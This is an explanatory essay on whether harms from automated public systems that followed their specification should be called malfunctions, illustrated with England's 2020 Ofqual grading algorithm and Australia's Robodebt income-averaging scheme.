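# Calling automated harms malfunctions when the system followed its specification

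## Specifications, faults and what the word malfunction means

When an automated system harms people, officials, journalists and software vendors often say that it malfunctioned, or that it had a bug or a glitch. In engineering, "malfunction" usually means that a system's behaviour departs from its specification, the statement of what it is supposed to do. Some automated harms do not fit that meaning, because the software did what its designers had specified. Public cases that raise this problem include England's 2020 exam grades, the Australian welfare-debt scheme known as Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

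A town council pays a winter heating allowance to poor households. Some recipients have moved away and still get the money, so the finance director orders staff to stop paying people who no longer live in the town. An official turns the order into a rule that every recipient is sent a letter and loses the allowance if no reply arrives within ten days of the date on it. A programmer writes code that applies the rule and counts the days correctly. In January the code ends the allowance of a woman who has spent two weeks in hospital and has not seen her post.

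The programmer and the woman are holding the program to different standards. The programmer would say it did not malfunction, and could show this by running the dates through again. The woman still lives in the town and cannot heat her flat, so she has good reason to think that something went wrong.

The ten-day rule is the council's specification. The implementation is the code, data and office procedures that carry it out. A malfunction, in the narrow sense, is behaviour that departs from the specification. A specification fault is a harm that arises because the system followed a specification that was wrong, unlawful or unfair, as when the woman lost her allowance.

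### What makes a text a specification

These definitions depend heavily on the word specification, whose meaning is unsettled. Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, found no single agreed meaning that survives close scrutiny, only a set of overlapping ones. The philosopher of computing Raymond Turner has described what these meanings have in common. In *Computational Intention* (2020), he argued that a text's content alone doesn't make it a specification, and that someone has to give it authority over something.

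His example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. By itself that is a piece of mathematics. It becomes a specification when a person decides that it governs a program P. From then on P is correct only if, for all numbers x, y and z,

P(x, y, z) → Gcd(x, y, z)

Under the definition, whenever the program returns z for the inputs x and y, z is their greatest common divisor. If a test turns up a counterexample, the programmer changes the program and leaves the definition alone. Someone who finds the same program on a scrap of paper might guess that it computes greatest common divisors. If a test turns up a counterexample to her guess, she drops the guess and keeps the program. The logical relation is the same in both cases, but they differ in which side must change.

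Turner applied this to software that clients order. Analysts start with a theory of what the client needs and revise it after interviews and focus groups. At some point they stop revising it and start judging the software by it. Turner borrowed Wittgenstein's phrase to say that the theory has "hardened into a rule". The council's official did much the same on thinner evidence. The official guessed that people in the town who do not reply have moved away, which a few telephone calls could have tested. Once the guess had become the ten-day rule, an unanswered letter to a hospital patient was treated as a reason to stop the payment rather than as evidence against the guess.

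### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish the programmer's standard from the woman's with the terms verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation checks that it serves its intended use, so the council's program would pass verification and fail validation. The field's international standard vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), sums up verification as "the system has been built right" and validation as "the right system has been built". According to a note in its entry on verification, a system can meet its stated requirements and still be unsuitable for the people who use it.

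The engineering vocabulary does not separate validation neatly from verification. One of its five definitions of validation is a check on whether a system satisfies specified requirements, which is what verification means. Its definitions of failure and fault matter more here. A failure is an inability to perform a required function, or a visible deviation from the specification. A fault, for which "bug" is a listed synonym, can be in the specification itself. An engineer could therefore report that the council's system contained a bug but never failed, at least if "required" means required by the specification. Ordinary speakers also use "bug" inconsistently, with some applying it only to coding mistakes and others including design mistakes.

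Computer scientists have often focused mostly on verification, which checks software against its specification. Turner (2018), in *Varieties of Correctness*, began by equating software that does not work with software that does not conform to its specification. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has doubts about that equation. Jackson (2018), in *a new way to think about specifications*, separated the need for a system from its specification and its implementation. He wrote that his field had devoted itself to correctness, the match between specification and implementation, and asked whether the match between specification and need had mattered more.

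Jackson used the case of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw in 1993 to question whether correct software is safe software. A braking control needed to be disabled exactly when the aircraft was in the air, but the specification disabled it exactly when the wheels were sending no pulses. The two conditions usually coincide. But when an aircraft has touched down and its wheels are not yet turning, software that follows the specification keeps the control disabled even though the aircraft is on the ground. The ten-day rule has the same structure, because the council's program used failure to reply as a proxy for having moved away.

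### Five levels of judgement

Verification and validation are two checks on a system, but more are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* distinguishes six levels: intention, specification, algorithm, program text, machine code and physical execution. Each level is the standard for judging the one below it, so a question about correctness can arise between any two adjacent levels. This scheme suits a software company, but when a public body makes decisions about citizens, problems tend to arise near the top of this list more than in the machine code, so a different division is more useful.

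| Level | In the council's case | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Law and public purpose | A statute obliges the council to help poor households with heating, and to hear people before ending a payment | The legislature passes an unjust statute |
| Policy instruction | The director orders staff to stop paying people who have moved away | The order leaves out the duty to hear people first |
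| Written rules | No reply within ten days ends the allowance | The rule catches people who still live in the town |
| Code | A program compares two dates | The program counts from the wrong date |
| Daily operation | Staff print and post letters and log the replies | The post room sends letters a week after the date on them |

In the original story, the code follows the written rule, but the rule doesn't match the director's instruction, which concerned people who had left. The instruction itself fell short of what the statute required. If the post room had held the letters back for a week, a healthy woman at home might have lost her allowance too, even though the code was correct and the rule gave her ten days on paper. That would be a malfunction of the system as a whole, though not of the program.

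A program can also malfunction without causing harm. If the programmer had typed 30 instead of the 10 in the rule, any engineer would have called the result a malfunction, but the woman would have kept her allowance.

So the sentence "it malfunctioned" is not very informative until the speaker says which standard the system failed to meet, and the speaker has some choice of standard. A lawyer who treats the statute as the specification can still say that the council's program malfunctioned, since it ended a payment without a hearing. On Turner's account, people confer authority on a text, and they can confer it on a statute as well as on a list of requirements. Buda and Primiero's theory of computational artefacts allows something similar, since users bring their own requirements, which may compete with the logical specification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describing their work,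 gives privacy and copyright law as examples of norms that bind a system whatever its specification contains. But a word that covers both an unlawful rule and a mistyped number is of little use to an investigator who has to find out which of them occurred. The narrow sense avoids this problem by tying malfunction to the written rules that the implementers worked from.

### Whether software can malfunction at all

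Some philosophers hold that even the narrow sense is too broad, and that software cannot malfunction in the way other machines do. A worn brake pad grips less well than it did when new, and less well than other pads of the same make, but software does not wear out. *When Good Software Goes Bad* (2014) argues that "virtual gears do not require lubrication", and that a bug discovered years later was a flaw in the original design or implementation from the start.

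The underlying distinction goes back to 1950, when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Turing separated errors of functioning, in which a faulty machine cannot execute its instructions, from errors of conclusion, in which a correct machine still fails at its task. An error of conclusion can arise when a program faithfully follows a specification that misstates what its users required, as in the council's case. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) expanded Turing's pair into a taxonomy. Conceptual errors are inconsistencies in the specification, material errors are mismatches between a program and its specification, and performable errors come from hardware. Malfunction, as philosophers of technology usually use the word, covers only one type of miscomputation. The ten-day rule contains no contradiction, but in this taxonomy it would probably count as a failure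 of the specification because it omits part of what the council wanted.

A year later, *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) gave the full argument, which begins by dividing malfunction into two kinds. An artefact dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of things of its type. It misfunctions when it does its job but also produces a harmful and avoidable side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats in the user's hand. Dysfunction involves a comparison with other artefacts of the same type, as when a worn brake pad works less well than other pads. Copies of a program share one design, so no copy can do worse than another unless the hardware is at fault. If every copy does the wrong thing, the fault is in the design.

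They gave the example of a programmer who means to multiply x by y but writes x + y by accident. Every copy of the program will add, and will add correctly. Their real example is a 2008 patch for the online game EVE Online, which used a file with the same name as the operating system's start-up file and left several thousand computers unable to start. All copies of the patch were alike, so no player had a defective one. They concluded that so-called software malfunctions are typically design errors for which only the designer can be responsible. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, extended the reasoning to hardware. A logic gate that drifts from computing AND to computing OR is damaged, but it still computes correctly by the rule that its new structure embodies. Dewhurst attributed supposed miscomputation to either hardware trouble or human error, though he did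 not mind people using the word informally.

This usage is stricter than the engineers'. By their standard, the program that adds has malfunctioned because its specification called for multiplication, and theirs is the more practical way to talk about public systems. The argument does refute the idea that software breaks down by itself, like a boiler. It is less helpful for identifying the designer. The programmer made the mistake in the multiplication example, but in the council's case the programmer made none, and the design error belongs to an official who may never have seen the code. Floridi and colleagues allowed for this by distinguishing whether an algorithm satisfies its specification from whether the specification fulfils anyone's intention.

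They also allowed one loose sense in which software can misfunction, when comparable software could do the same job without the side effect. This supports the woman's case, because a program that prompted a clerk to telephone people before ending their payments would also have removed the recipients who had left, and it would have spared her. The council's program therefore misfunctioned in this loose sense, even though it followed its specification exactly. The concession is small, since they doubted that such cases are genuine malfunctions and traced them back to design and specification.

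The main objection to the argument is that it misdescribes programming. *Can't Software Malfunction?* (de Haas and Houkes, 2025) argues that it rests on two assumptions that do not hold in current practice: that an engineer has complete control over what the machine does, and that software is a self-contained unit. Software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and processes are involved in creating and running it. Its performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure or a design error. In a short summary of the paper, de Haas added that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why it failed and who could have anticipated it.

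The objection seems right about large systems assembled from other people's components. It is much weaker when the harmful part of a system is one line of arithmetic that an official wrote and a manager approved. In such cases we can tell what failed and why, and the difficulty is more often that the answer involves several people.

### Specified, intended, foreseen, tolerated

Floridi and colleagues asked why an oven that scorches the kitchen floor is defective but a car that pollutes the air is not. Nobody designs a car to pollute, but engineers know that it will, and manufacturers build it anyway. Floridi and colleagues answered that other ovens don't scorch the floor, whereas any engine that burns fuel pollutes. They expected polluting cars to be considered defective as clean vehicles became available at a similar cost.

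Even when it is settled whether the harm was avoidable, calling it a malfunction tends to blur several facts about the makers' state of mind, in the council's case as in the car example. The council specified in writing that anyone who did not reply within ten days would lose the allowance. Its intention was to stop paying people who had left. Whether it foresaw that hospital patients would lose money depends on what its staff knew at the time, and a clerk's memo warning of this would be good evidence that it did. If the director read the memo and went ahead, thinking that patients could always appeal, then the council tolerated the harm, accepting it for the sake of the saving without wanting it.

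These can combine in almost any way. The council specified that the woman's payment should stop but did not intend that result. Everyone in the office might have intended an exemption for hospital patients without anyone writing it down. A harm can also be foreseeable without anyone having foreseen it. An official who never thought about hospital patients was careless, which is a different charge from reading the warning and taking no action. The evidence for each is also found in different places. The code and the rulebook show what the council specified but almost nothing about what it tolerated. The best evidence of that is usually what managers did after the first complaints arrived.

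Such findings matter for accountability, the duty of a person or body to explain a decision and face its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three conditions that most accounts set for moral responsibility, a related idea: some control over the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. Computing complicates the first condition because many people contribute to a system, which makes it hard to establish who was responsible for what. It also complicates the second, because the designers of an automated decision system set in advance how it will decide and rarely see what happens to the people affected.

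Framing an event means describing it in words that suggest what caused it and who is responsible. If a council spokesman says the heating system malfunctioned, he encourages reporters to call the software supplier. If he says it worked as designed, they may ask who approved the design or conclude that the woman should have answered her letter.

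## England's 2020 exam grades and the "mutant algorithm"

On 26 August 2020 Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their exam grades. In a statement to MPs published on 2 September (Ofqual, 2020), Roger Taylor, who chaired the exam regulator Ofqual, conceded that the grading approach had failed to win public confidence, even where "it was operating exactly as we had intended it to".

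Ofqual used the algorithm to award grades after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. It covered A levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and universities use to choose their students, and GCSEs, which pupils take at 16. A-level pupils got their grades on 13 August. About four in ten of those grades were lower than the ones their teachers had submitted, and Ofqual abandoned the algorithm four days later. Taylor's description was the more accurate of the two, but it does not show which part of the specification was at fault, because a minister wrote one part and Ofqual wrote the rest.

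### From a minister's letter to a formula

Ofqual had not wanted calculated grades. Its leaders explained the history to the House of Commons Education Committee on 2 September (*Oral evidence*, 2020). On 16 March the regulator had sent ministers a paper of options. Its first choice was to hold the exams with pupils sitting further apart, its second was to hold them later, and its third was to use calculated grades. Ofqual warned in the paper that adjusting teachers' estimates in a way fair to every pupil would be "challenging, if not impossible".

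Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled the exams on 18 March. Taylor told MPs that Williamson had done this without consulting Ofqual further. Williamson disputed this two weeks later, in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) of 16 September. He said that officials and regulators had met on 17 March, and that by the next day Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, no longer thought summer exams were viable.

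The written instruction followed on 31 March. In *Direction under s 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act*, Williamson (2020) told Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". In the same letter, he said that pupils should get results "based on their exam centres' judgements of their ability" ("centre" is the exam boards' word for a school or college). These two demands conflict if teachers grade generously, and research had already suggested that they usually do. The letter did not specify whether the profile had to stay similar across the country or in each school.

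The letter was also not strictly binding. Williamson told MPs that Ofqual only had to have regard to it. Taylor said Ofqual could refuse a direction that contradicted its legal duties to keep grades valid, hold standards steady and command public confidence, but it chose to go ahead.

Schools then sent in two judgements for every pupil in every subject. These were the grade the pupil would most likely have achieved, which Ofqual called the centre assessment grade, and the pupil's place in a rank order. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a technical report of more than 300 pages published on results day, explains that Ofqual wanted both because teachers rank pupils more accurately than they predict grades.

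Ofqual consulted the public in April. More than 12,700 people replied, and 89% of respondents agreed with the aims of standardisation, the statistical adjustment of teachers' grades. This is good evidence of support for adjusting the grades somehow, but not for the method used, since respondents had not seen one. Ofqual withheld the algebra and the definition of a small class until results day, arguing that pupils could otherwise have worked out their grades early.

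Ofqual's staff worked with about 20 technical experts from the exam boards and tested 11 or 12 approaches on the 2019 results. They picked the one that predicted those results best without systematically affecting groups such as ethnic minorities. They also wanted a method that four exam boards could run and schools could understand. Before the testing, Ofqual had decided on principle that a school's past results should outweigh its teachers' grades, because some schools would be more generous than others and combining the two would reward the generous ones. The testing relied on the assumption that schools would rank their pupils correctly. Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's director of strategy and research, agreed at the hearing that some rank orders must have contained errors.

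### How the formula graded a class of 35

For each school and subject, the chosen method first predicted what share of this year's pupils should reach each grade or better:

P = c + r(q − p)

- c is the share of the school's earlier pupils who reached that grade or better in the subject, in this example over the three years from 2017 to 2019.
- q is the share of this year's pupils who would reach it if pupils at this school did as well as pupils across the country with similar earlier results.
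- p is the same prediction for the school's earlier pupils.
- r is the proportion of pupils for whom Ofqual had those earlier results, taken from this year's class or from the past ones, whichever is lower.

The bracket therefore measures how much stronger or weaker this year's class is than earlier classes, and r shrinks the correction when the records are incomplete. If nobody in the class has a record, r is zero and the prediction is the school's past results.

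Ofqual worked through the case of a school with 35 A-level pupils in one subject. In the three previous years 6 of its 89 pupils had earned an A*, the top grade, so c is 6.7%. To find q, Ofqual divided pupils nationally into ten bands by their average GCSE result and noted how each band had later done in the subject. In the top band 36.1% had earned an A*, and in the second band 9.2%. This year's class had four pupils in each of those bands and 23 in lower ones. Multiplying each band's success rate by the number of pupils in it, and adding up, gives 2.0 expected A*s among the 31 pupils with GCSE records, or 6.5%. The same sum for the earlier pupils gives 5.2%. The match rate r is 31 out of 35, or 0.89. So:

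P = 6.7% + 0.89 × (6.5% − 5.2%) = 7.9%

Of 35 pupils, 7.9% is 2.75, which rounds to three, so the three pupils the teachers had ranked highest get an A*. For grade B or better, the calculation is 42.7% + 0.89 × (43.7% − 38.3%) = 47.5%, which rounds to the top 17 pupils.

The formula predicts that 96.9% of the class will get at least an E, the lowest pass. The remaining 3.1% is about one pupil, so the pupil in 35th place, at the bottom of the class, gets a provisional U (ungraded). This happens because four of the school's 89 earlier pupils had failed.

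The calculation has no term for the grade the teachers gave. Even if they had given the last pupil a C, the provisional result would still be a U. At a school where nobody had earned an A* in three years, c is zero, and if this year's class is no stronger than the earlier ones, P is zero too. The school's best ever mathematician would then get a provisional A at most. The teachers' judgement entered through the rank order, so Ofqual could say that it had used centres' judgements as the minister asked, but a rank conveys much less of a teacher's judgement than a grade does.

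### National boundaries and small classes

These grades were provisional because Ofqual still had to make the national totals come out right. It gave each pupil an invented mark, on a scale with 100 marks to a grade, so that an E began at 100 and an A* at 600:

mark = 100 × [k + (P<sub>k</sub> − (rank − 0.5)/n) / (P<sub>k</sub> − P<sub>k+1</sub>)]

Here k is the provisional grade as a number, from 0 for a U to 6 for an A*, and n is the size of the class. P<sub>k</sub> is the predicted share at that grade or better, and P<sub>k+1</sub> is the share at the next grade up or better (zero above A*). The third-ranked pupil in the example gets a mark of about 609, and the last gets about 46. The exam boards then pooled pupils' marks across the country and set one boundary for each grade in each subject, at the point where the national share matched a statistical prediction. If the A* boundary had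 risen to 610, the third-ranked pupil would have dropped to an A. The last pupil would have received an E instead of a U only if the E boundary had fallen from 100 to 46.

This national step carried out Williamson's request for a similar profile quite directly. Ofqual itself chose to do this by holding each school to its own past results. The letter asked for an approach "standardised across centres", which gives that choice some support, but those words allow other readings.

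Percentages of past results mean little when a class has three pupils, so Ofqual made an exception for small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the school's entry over the comparison years, an average that stays close to the smaller number:

H = 1 / (0.5/n<sub>current</sub> + 0.5/n<sub>past</sub>)

If H was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. If H was above 15, the formula alone applied. For values in between, Ofqual blended the two, with a weight of (15 − H)/10 on the teachers' distribution of grades. A school with 8 pupils this year and 24 over the previous three years has an H of 12, so the teachers' grades count for 30%. The class of 35 is far above the upper limit.

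Ofqual expected this exception to raise results because it let generous grades through. It considered offsetting the rise by lowering grades in larger classes, but accepted higher national results instead because the adjustment would have penalised pupils in those classes for other schools' generosity. In A-level music, where 69% of schools had small entries, the share of pupils at grade A or above was 17.5 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction. In psychology, where 8% of schools had small entries, it was half a percentage point higher. On results day, Ofqual wrote that such outcomes were "indicative of the standardisation approach operating as intended". Almost three weeks later, Taylor told MPs much the same about the whole system.

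### The grades that pupils received

Teachers had been generous, by about as much as the research suggested. Their grades would have given 37.7% of A-level entries an A or better, compared with 25.2% in 2019. After standardisation, the figure was 27.6%. Ofqual lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, about 281,000 of 718,276, and raised 2.2%. Most of the lowered entries dropped by one grade, and 3.5% of all entries dropped by two or more.

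The small-class rule disproportionately benefited private schools, which run more small classes. The share of entries graded A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points on 2019 at private schools, 2.0 at comprehensive schools and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges, which teach in large groups. Taylor admitted that Ofqual had known about this advantage and found no way to remove it. He added that standardisation had still reduced private schools' lead compared with leaving teachers' grades unchanged. His claim is consistent with these rises because it compares the 2020 results with the teachers' grades, which had not yet been awarded, rather than with the 2019 results.

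Taylor said in the statement that about 0.2% of grades were anomalous and that the main concern was bright pupils at schools with historically low results. MPs found this hard to reconcile with reports from their constituencies. Christian Wakeford told the Education Committee that more than 70% of students at one college had lost grades, and that some straight-A pupils had received Ds. The figures differ because Ofqual looked for pupils whose teacher-assigned grades stood out from those of others at the same school. A pupil who fell from an A to a B along with many classmates did not count as an anomaly, even if the pupil lost a university place as a result.

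The argument over disadvantaged pupils also depended on which figures were compared. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) showed that standardisation had cut the share of entries graded C or above by 10.42 percentage points for poorer pupils and 8.34 for better-off pupils. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020), a report in the education press, published these figures alongside Ofqual's denial of any systematic bias. Robert Halfon, who chaired the Education Committee, confronted Taylor with the figures. The same tables contain data that could be used to answer Halfon's charge.

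| A-level entries | C or above: low status | C or above: high status | Gap | A or above: low status | A or above: high status | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 results | 72.6% | 80.3% | 7.7 | 20.0% | 27.6% | 7.6 |
| Teachers' grades, 2020 | 85.0% | 89.3% | 4.3 | 31.4% | 39.7% | 8.4 |
| Calculated grades, 2020 | 74.6% | 81.0% | 6.4 | 21.0% | 28.3% | 7.3 |

The gaps are in percentage points, calculated before rounding. At grade C, standardisation lowered poorer pupils' results more, as critics said. This left a wider gap than teachers' grades would have, though still a narrower one than in 2019. At grade A, standardisation lowered better-off pupils' results slightly more. Ofqual also pointed out that teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged pupils' grades by more, and that better-off pupils' grades had less room for inflation because they were already higher. Ofqual's later *Summer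 2020 results analysis* (2020) again found no evidence of systematic bias in the calculated grades.

Ofqual had the stronger case in this dispute on averages, but most of the anger was about individual grades. A formula can leave the gap between rich and poor pupils unchanged and still give a strong pupil at a weak school the grade that a weaker predecessor had earned. Ofqual's comparisons of groups could not have detected that.

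### Warnings, reversal and resignations

Little of this surprised the people in charge. After the March advice, a paper of 1 May told a group of ministers that many pupils and schools might be dissatisfied with their grades, and that public confidence was at risk. In July the Education Committee asked Ofqual to publish the model for scrutiny. Jon Coles, who ran a large chain of state schools, wrote to Williamson about the algorithm, and Williamson and the schools minister, Nick Gibb, each met him. Williamson told MPs that these concerns led Ofqual to widen the grounds for appeal on 6 August.

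The next day Ofqual and the education department briefed Downing Street. Julie Swan, Ofqual's director for general qualifications, told MPs that the briefing paper covered the risks to pupils who were unlike others at their school and to schools that had expected better results that year, as well as the effect on small entries, including those of private schools. The briefing came 19 days before the prime minister spoke of a "mutant algorithm". It is not known from the hearings whether Johnson read the paper, but his office had a fair description of what the algorithm would do.

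By then Scotland was facing protests over its own moderated grades, which it soon withdrew. On 13 August, as pupils in England opened their results, Williamson (2020) wrote in a second *Direction under s 129(6)* that he was confident the vast majority would get the grades they deserved. As an extra safeguard, he told Ofqual to let schools appeal if a pupil had done better in a valid mock exam. Ofqual had advised against such appeals because few pupils had sat a full set of mock papers under exam conditions.

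Accounts of the following weekend conflict. Ofqual published its rules for mock appeals at about three o'clock on Saturday 15 August, after clearing them with Williamson's office. Taylor said that Williamson phoned that evening to ask that Ofqual's board reconsider, and that the board met at around ten and took the rules down. Williamson agreed that he had pressed for more generous terms but denied asking Ofqual to remove anything. By Sunday evening Ofqual had decided that it could no longer defend the calculated grades in an orderly way. According to Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, it told the exam boards on 17 August to reissue every A-level grade as the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one.

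Collier resigned as chief regulator on 25 August. The next day, when Johnson made his remark, the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the education department, would leave because the prime minister wanted "fresh official leadership". Halfon asked Williamson several times whether these officials' advice had been wrong, and got no direct answer. Williamson stayed in office, as did Taylor for the time being.

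### Mutant, intended or inconsistent

Calling an algorithm a "mutant" suggests that its code had changed from what its makers designed, which would be a malfunction in the narrow sense. Johnson may have meant only that the results were monstrous. On 2 September Ian Mearns, a Labour MP, took the word literally and asked Ofqual when the algorithm had mutated. Meadows answered, "I don't believe that the algorithm ever mutated."

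The evidence supports her. Ofqual had fixed the method in regulations before the exam boards ran it, and no MP at that hearing produced a case in which the boards' calculations departed from the rules. The closest case involved GCSEs. In some subjects, weaker pupils take an easier "foundation" paper on which nobody can score above grade 5, but standardisation had given a few of these pupils higher grades. Kim Johnson, another Labour member, called the grades errors, and they did look like a bug. But Meadows explained that Ofqual had deliberately removed the ceiling because nobody had sat the paper that made it necessary.

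Taylor could truthfully say that the system had worked as intended, and he apologised in the same statement. Ofqual did not deny that pupils had suffered, but it used the success of the calculation to place the failure elsewhere. Taylor told the Education Committee that the "fundamental mistake" had been to expect the public ever to accept such grades, and that the decision to use standardised grades had been the secretary of state's. Halfon summed up the written statement as "Not me, guv", which was a little harsh, since Taylor also accepted that the design of the algorithm was entirely Ofqual's decision.

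Williamson told the Education Committee that calculated grades had been the right policy but that there had been "too many inconsistencies in the grades". In the same session he said that flaws had become obvious despite Ofqual's testing, and that the implementation could not keep public confidence. He used "implementation" loosely, since the exam boards had applied Ofqual's rules faithfully and his objection was to the rules themselves. Of the five levels at which a public system can go wrong, Williamson blamed the written rules and Ofqual blamed the policy instruction. Only the prime minister's phrase "mutant algorithm" suggested a fault in the code.

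Michelle Dyson, director for qualifications at Williamson's department, testified that the only data the department had before results week were two sets of figures. One set showed how far Ofqual had lowered grades for students from different social backgrounds. The department therefore knew about the most politically sensitive result in advance, though it probably could not have foreseen individual cases from it.

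### Whether a better algorithm would have helped

Taylor concluded that a "better" algorithm would not have made the outcome significantly more acceptable. If this is right, the fault lay in asking for a formula, and Ofqual's choice of which one to use hardly mattered.

His best argument was an example in which 1,000 pupils each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them have a bad day and get a B. A statistical method that keeps to the usual spread of grades must also give about 200 of them a B, but no exam has shown which 200. Each of the 1,000 can reasonably say that an A was the likely result. Ofqual thought that roughly a third of pupils would get a grade one higher or one lower than they would have earned in the exam, and it had no way to identify them. It had taken comfort from ordinary marking being about equally imprecise. The arithmetic comparison is fair, but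 an examiner who makes a mistake is at least judging something the pupil wrote.

The minister's instruction made matters worse, and any other method that followed it would have disappointed a similar number of people. Teachers had put 37.7% of entries at A or above. Matching the previous year's 25.2% would have meant lowering a third of those grades to B or below, though Ofqual lowered somewhat fewer.

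Critics replied that other choices were open. Halfon pressed Ofqual on why it had not blended teachers' grades with the statistics, as Coles had wanted. Ofqual's own report contains a formula that would have done so in every class, whatever its size:

P′ = (H × P + 6f) / (H + 6)

Ofqual rejected a blend of the statistical prediction (P) and the share of pupils whom teachers put at the grade or above (f), weighted by a measure of class size (H), because even fairly large classes would have ended up some distance from the statistical prediction. The distance would have been small. In the class of 35, H is about 51, and the teachers' grades would have had a weight of about 11%. If the teachers had failed nobody, the predicted share of failures would have fallen from 3.1% to 2.8%. That is still closer to one pupil than to none, so the pupil in 35th place would still have received a provisional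 U. Giving the teachers' grades much more weight would have spared that pupil the U, but it would also have restored most of the grade inflation.

A limit on individual losses would have done more. Forbidding any result more than one grade below the teachers' own would have changed 3.5% of A-level entries, roughly 25,000 grades, and reversed about a tenth of the total reduction. Just as many pupils would have been marked down, but none by more than one grade in any subject, and most of the stories of A students getting Ds would not have occurred. Taylor told MPs that Ofqual had looked for extra rules to catch anomalies in advance, but that its lawyers thought them arbitrary. That objection is reasonable for rules that single out particular pupils, but less convincing for a limit that applies to everybody, and the cut-offs of 5 and 15 for small classes were no less arbitrary.

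Ofqual also had about two months between receiving the teachers' grades in June and issuing results. David Johnston, a Conservative MP, asked why it had not asked schools to name the strong pupils who would be held back by their school's past results, as schools already do in university references. Taylor replied that Ofqual had been exploring a way for exam boards to alert likely cases on results day, until the new appeal over mock exams superseded it. This partial remedy for the 0.2% would have come only after those pupils had seen their results.

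Taylor's main evidence from outside England was that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also withdrew moderated grades, and that Scotland had given teachers' grades more influence without making the results more acceptable. This evidence carries some weight, but the four cases were not independent. Scotland's reversal came days before the English results and showed pupils that a government would give way. Taylor himself also named a condition unrelated to any formula. Ministers had expected disappointed pupils to sit exams in the autumn and take up their university places in January. By July it was clear that most universities would not hold places open that long, so for many people a calculated grade that might have been provisional had become final.

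His claim is therefore believable about public acceptance, at least while the overall distribution of grades could not change. It is a weaker defence of the formula Ofqual chose, because a system can be just as unpopular while doing less damage to the pupils it treats worst. Taylor also told MPs that a regulator unable to replicate exam grades should not pretend that it can. Ofqual had raised an alternative in March, a certificate from teachers that would not have claimed to match an exam result, and universities could have used it to choose their students.

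## Robodebt, a rule that officials said was working

Ofqual abandoned its algorithm four days after A-level results day, but the Australian government kept its automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, known as Robodebt, for almost three years after heavy public criticism began. In January 2017, as hundreds of people publicly disputed their debts, ministers answered that the system was working. They were largely right in the narrow sense that the software applied the rules the department had written, but those rules produced debts that people did not owe.

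### How averaging turned a true report into a debt

The Department of Human Services paid benefits through a programme called Centrelink. People on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, because the law bases each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's earnings. Employers reported earnings separately to the Australian Taxation Office, normally as one annual figure. The department had been comparing the two sets of records since 2004. The comparison turned up about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a review by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The department had the staff to investigate about 20,000 of them.

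Those investigations were slow because an officer had to find out what the person had earned in each fortnight. The officer asked for payslips and, if none came, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer could spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights only after trying "every possible means". The department warned staff in its manual that averaging would give a wrong result for people who had worked for only part of the year, and might for people whose pay varied greatly.

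Robodebt turned this last resort into the normal procedure. The department sent people a letter with the tax office's figure and gave them 21 days to confirm or correct it online. If someone did not reply, or accounted for only some of the fortnights, the system spread the unexplained income evenly over the employment period the employer had reported to the tax office. It compared each fortnight's share with what the person had reported, treated any excess as undeclared earnings and recalculated the benefit, and the department demanded the difference. At first it also added a 10% recovery fee automatically if the person had not replied. The department no longer asked employers for payroll records, so people who disputed a debt had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for work done six years earlier. It expected to carry out about 783,000 of these reviews in 2016–17.

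Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13, in which she earns nothing. She truthfully reports zero every time. Her employer has given the whole financial year as her period of employment. Her annual income is A$26,000, and the system calculates:

26,000 / 26 = 1,000

She therefore seems to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight in which she reported nothing, or A$13,000 in all.

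To turn that into a debt, the department applies an income test. The real Australian rates are complicated, so suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50. The department paid her A$500, so it claims back A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total.

Her case can be compared with that of a man who did cheat. He earned A$2,000 a fortnight in the 13 fortnights when he was drawing benefit, and reported none of it. He neither worked nor claimed for the rest of the year, but his employer, like hers, gave the whole year as his period of employment.

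| | Honest claimant | Claimant who hid a job |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Reported earnings in those fortnights | A$0 | A$0 |
| Annual total at the tax office | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Real overpayment | A$0 | A$6,500 |
| Debt by averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

Averaging charges them the same amount because an annual total does not record when they earned the money, which is the only difference between them.

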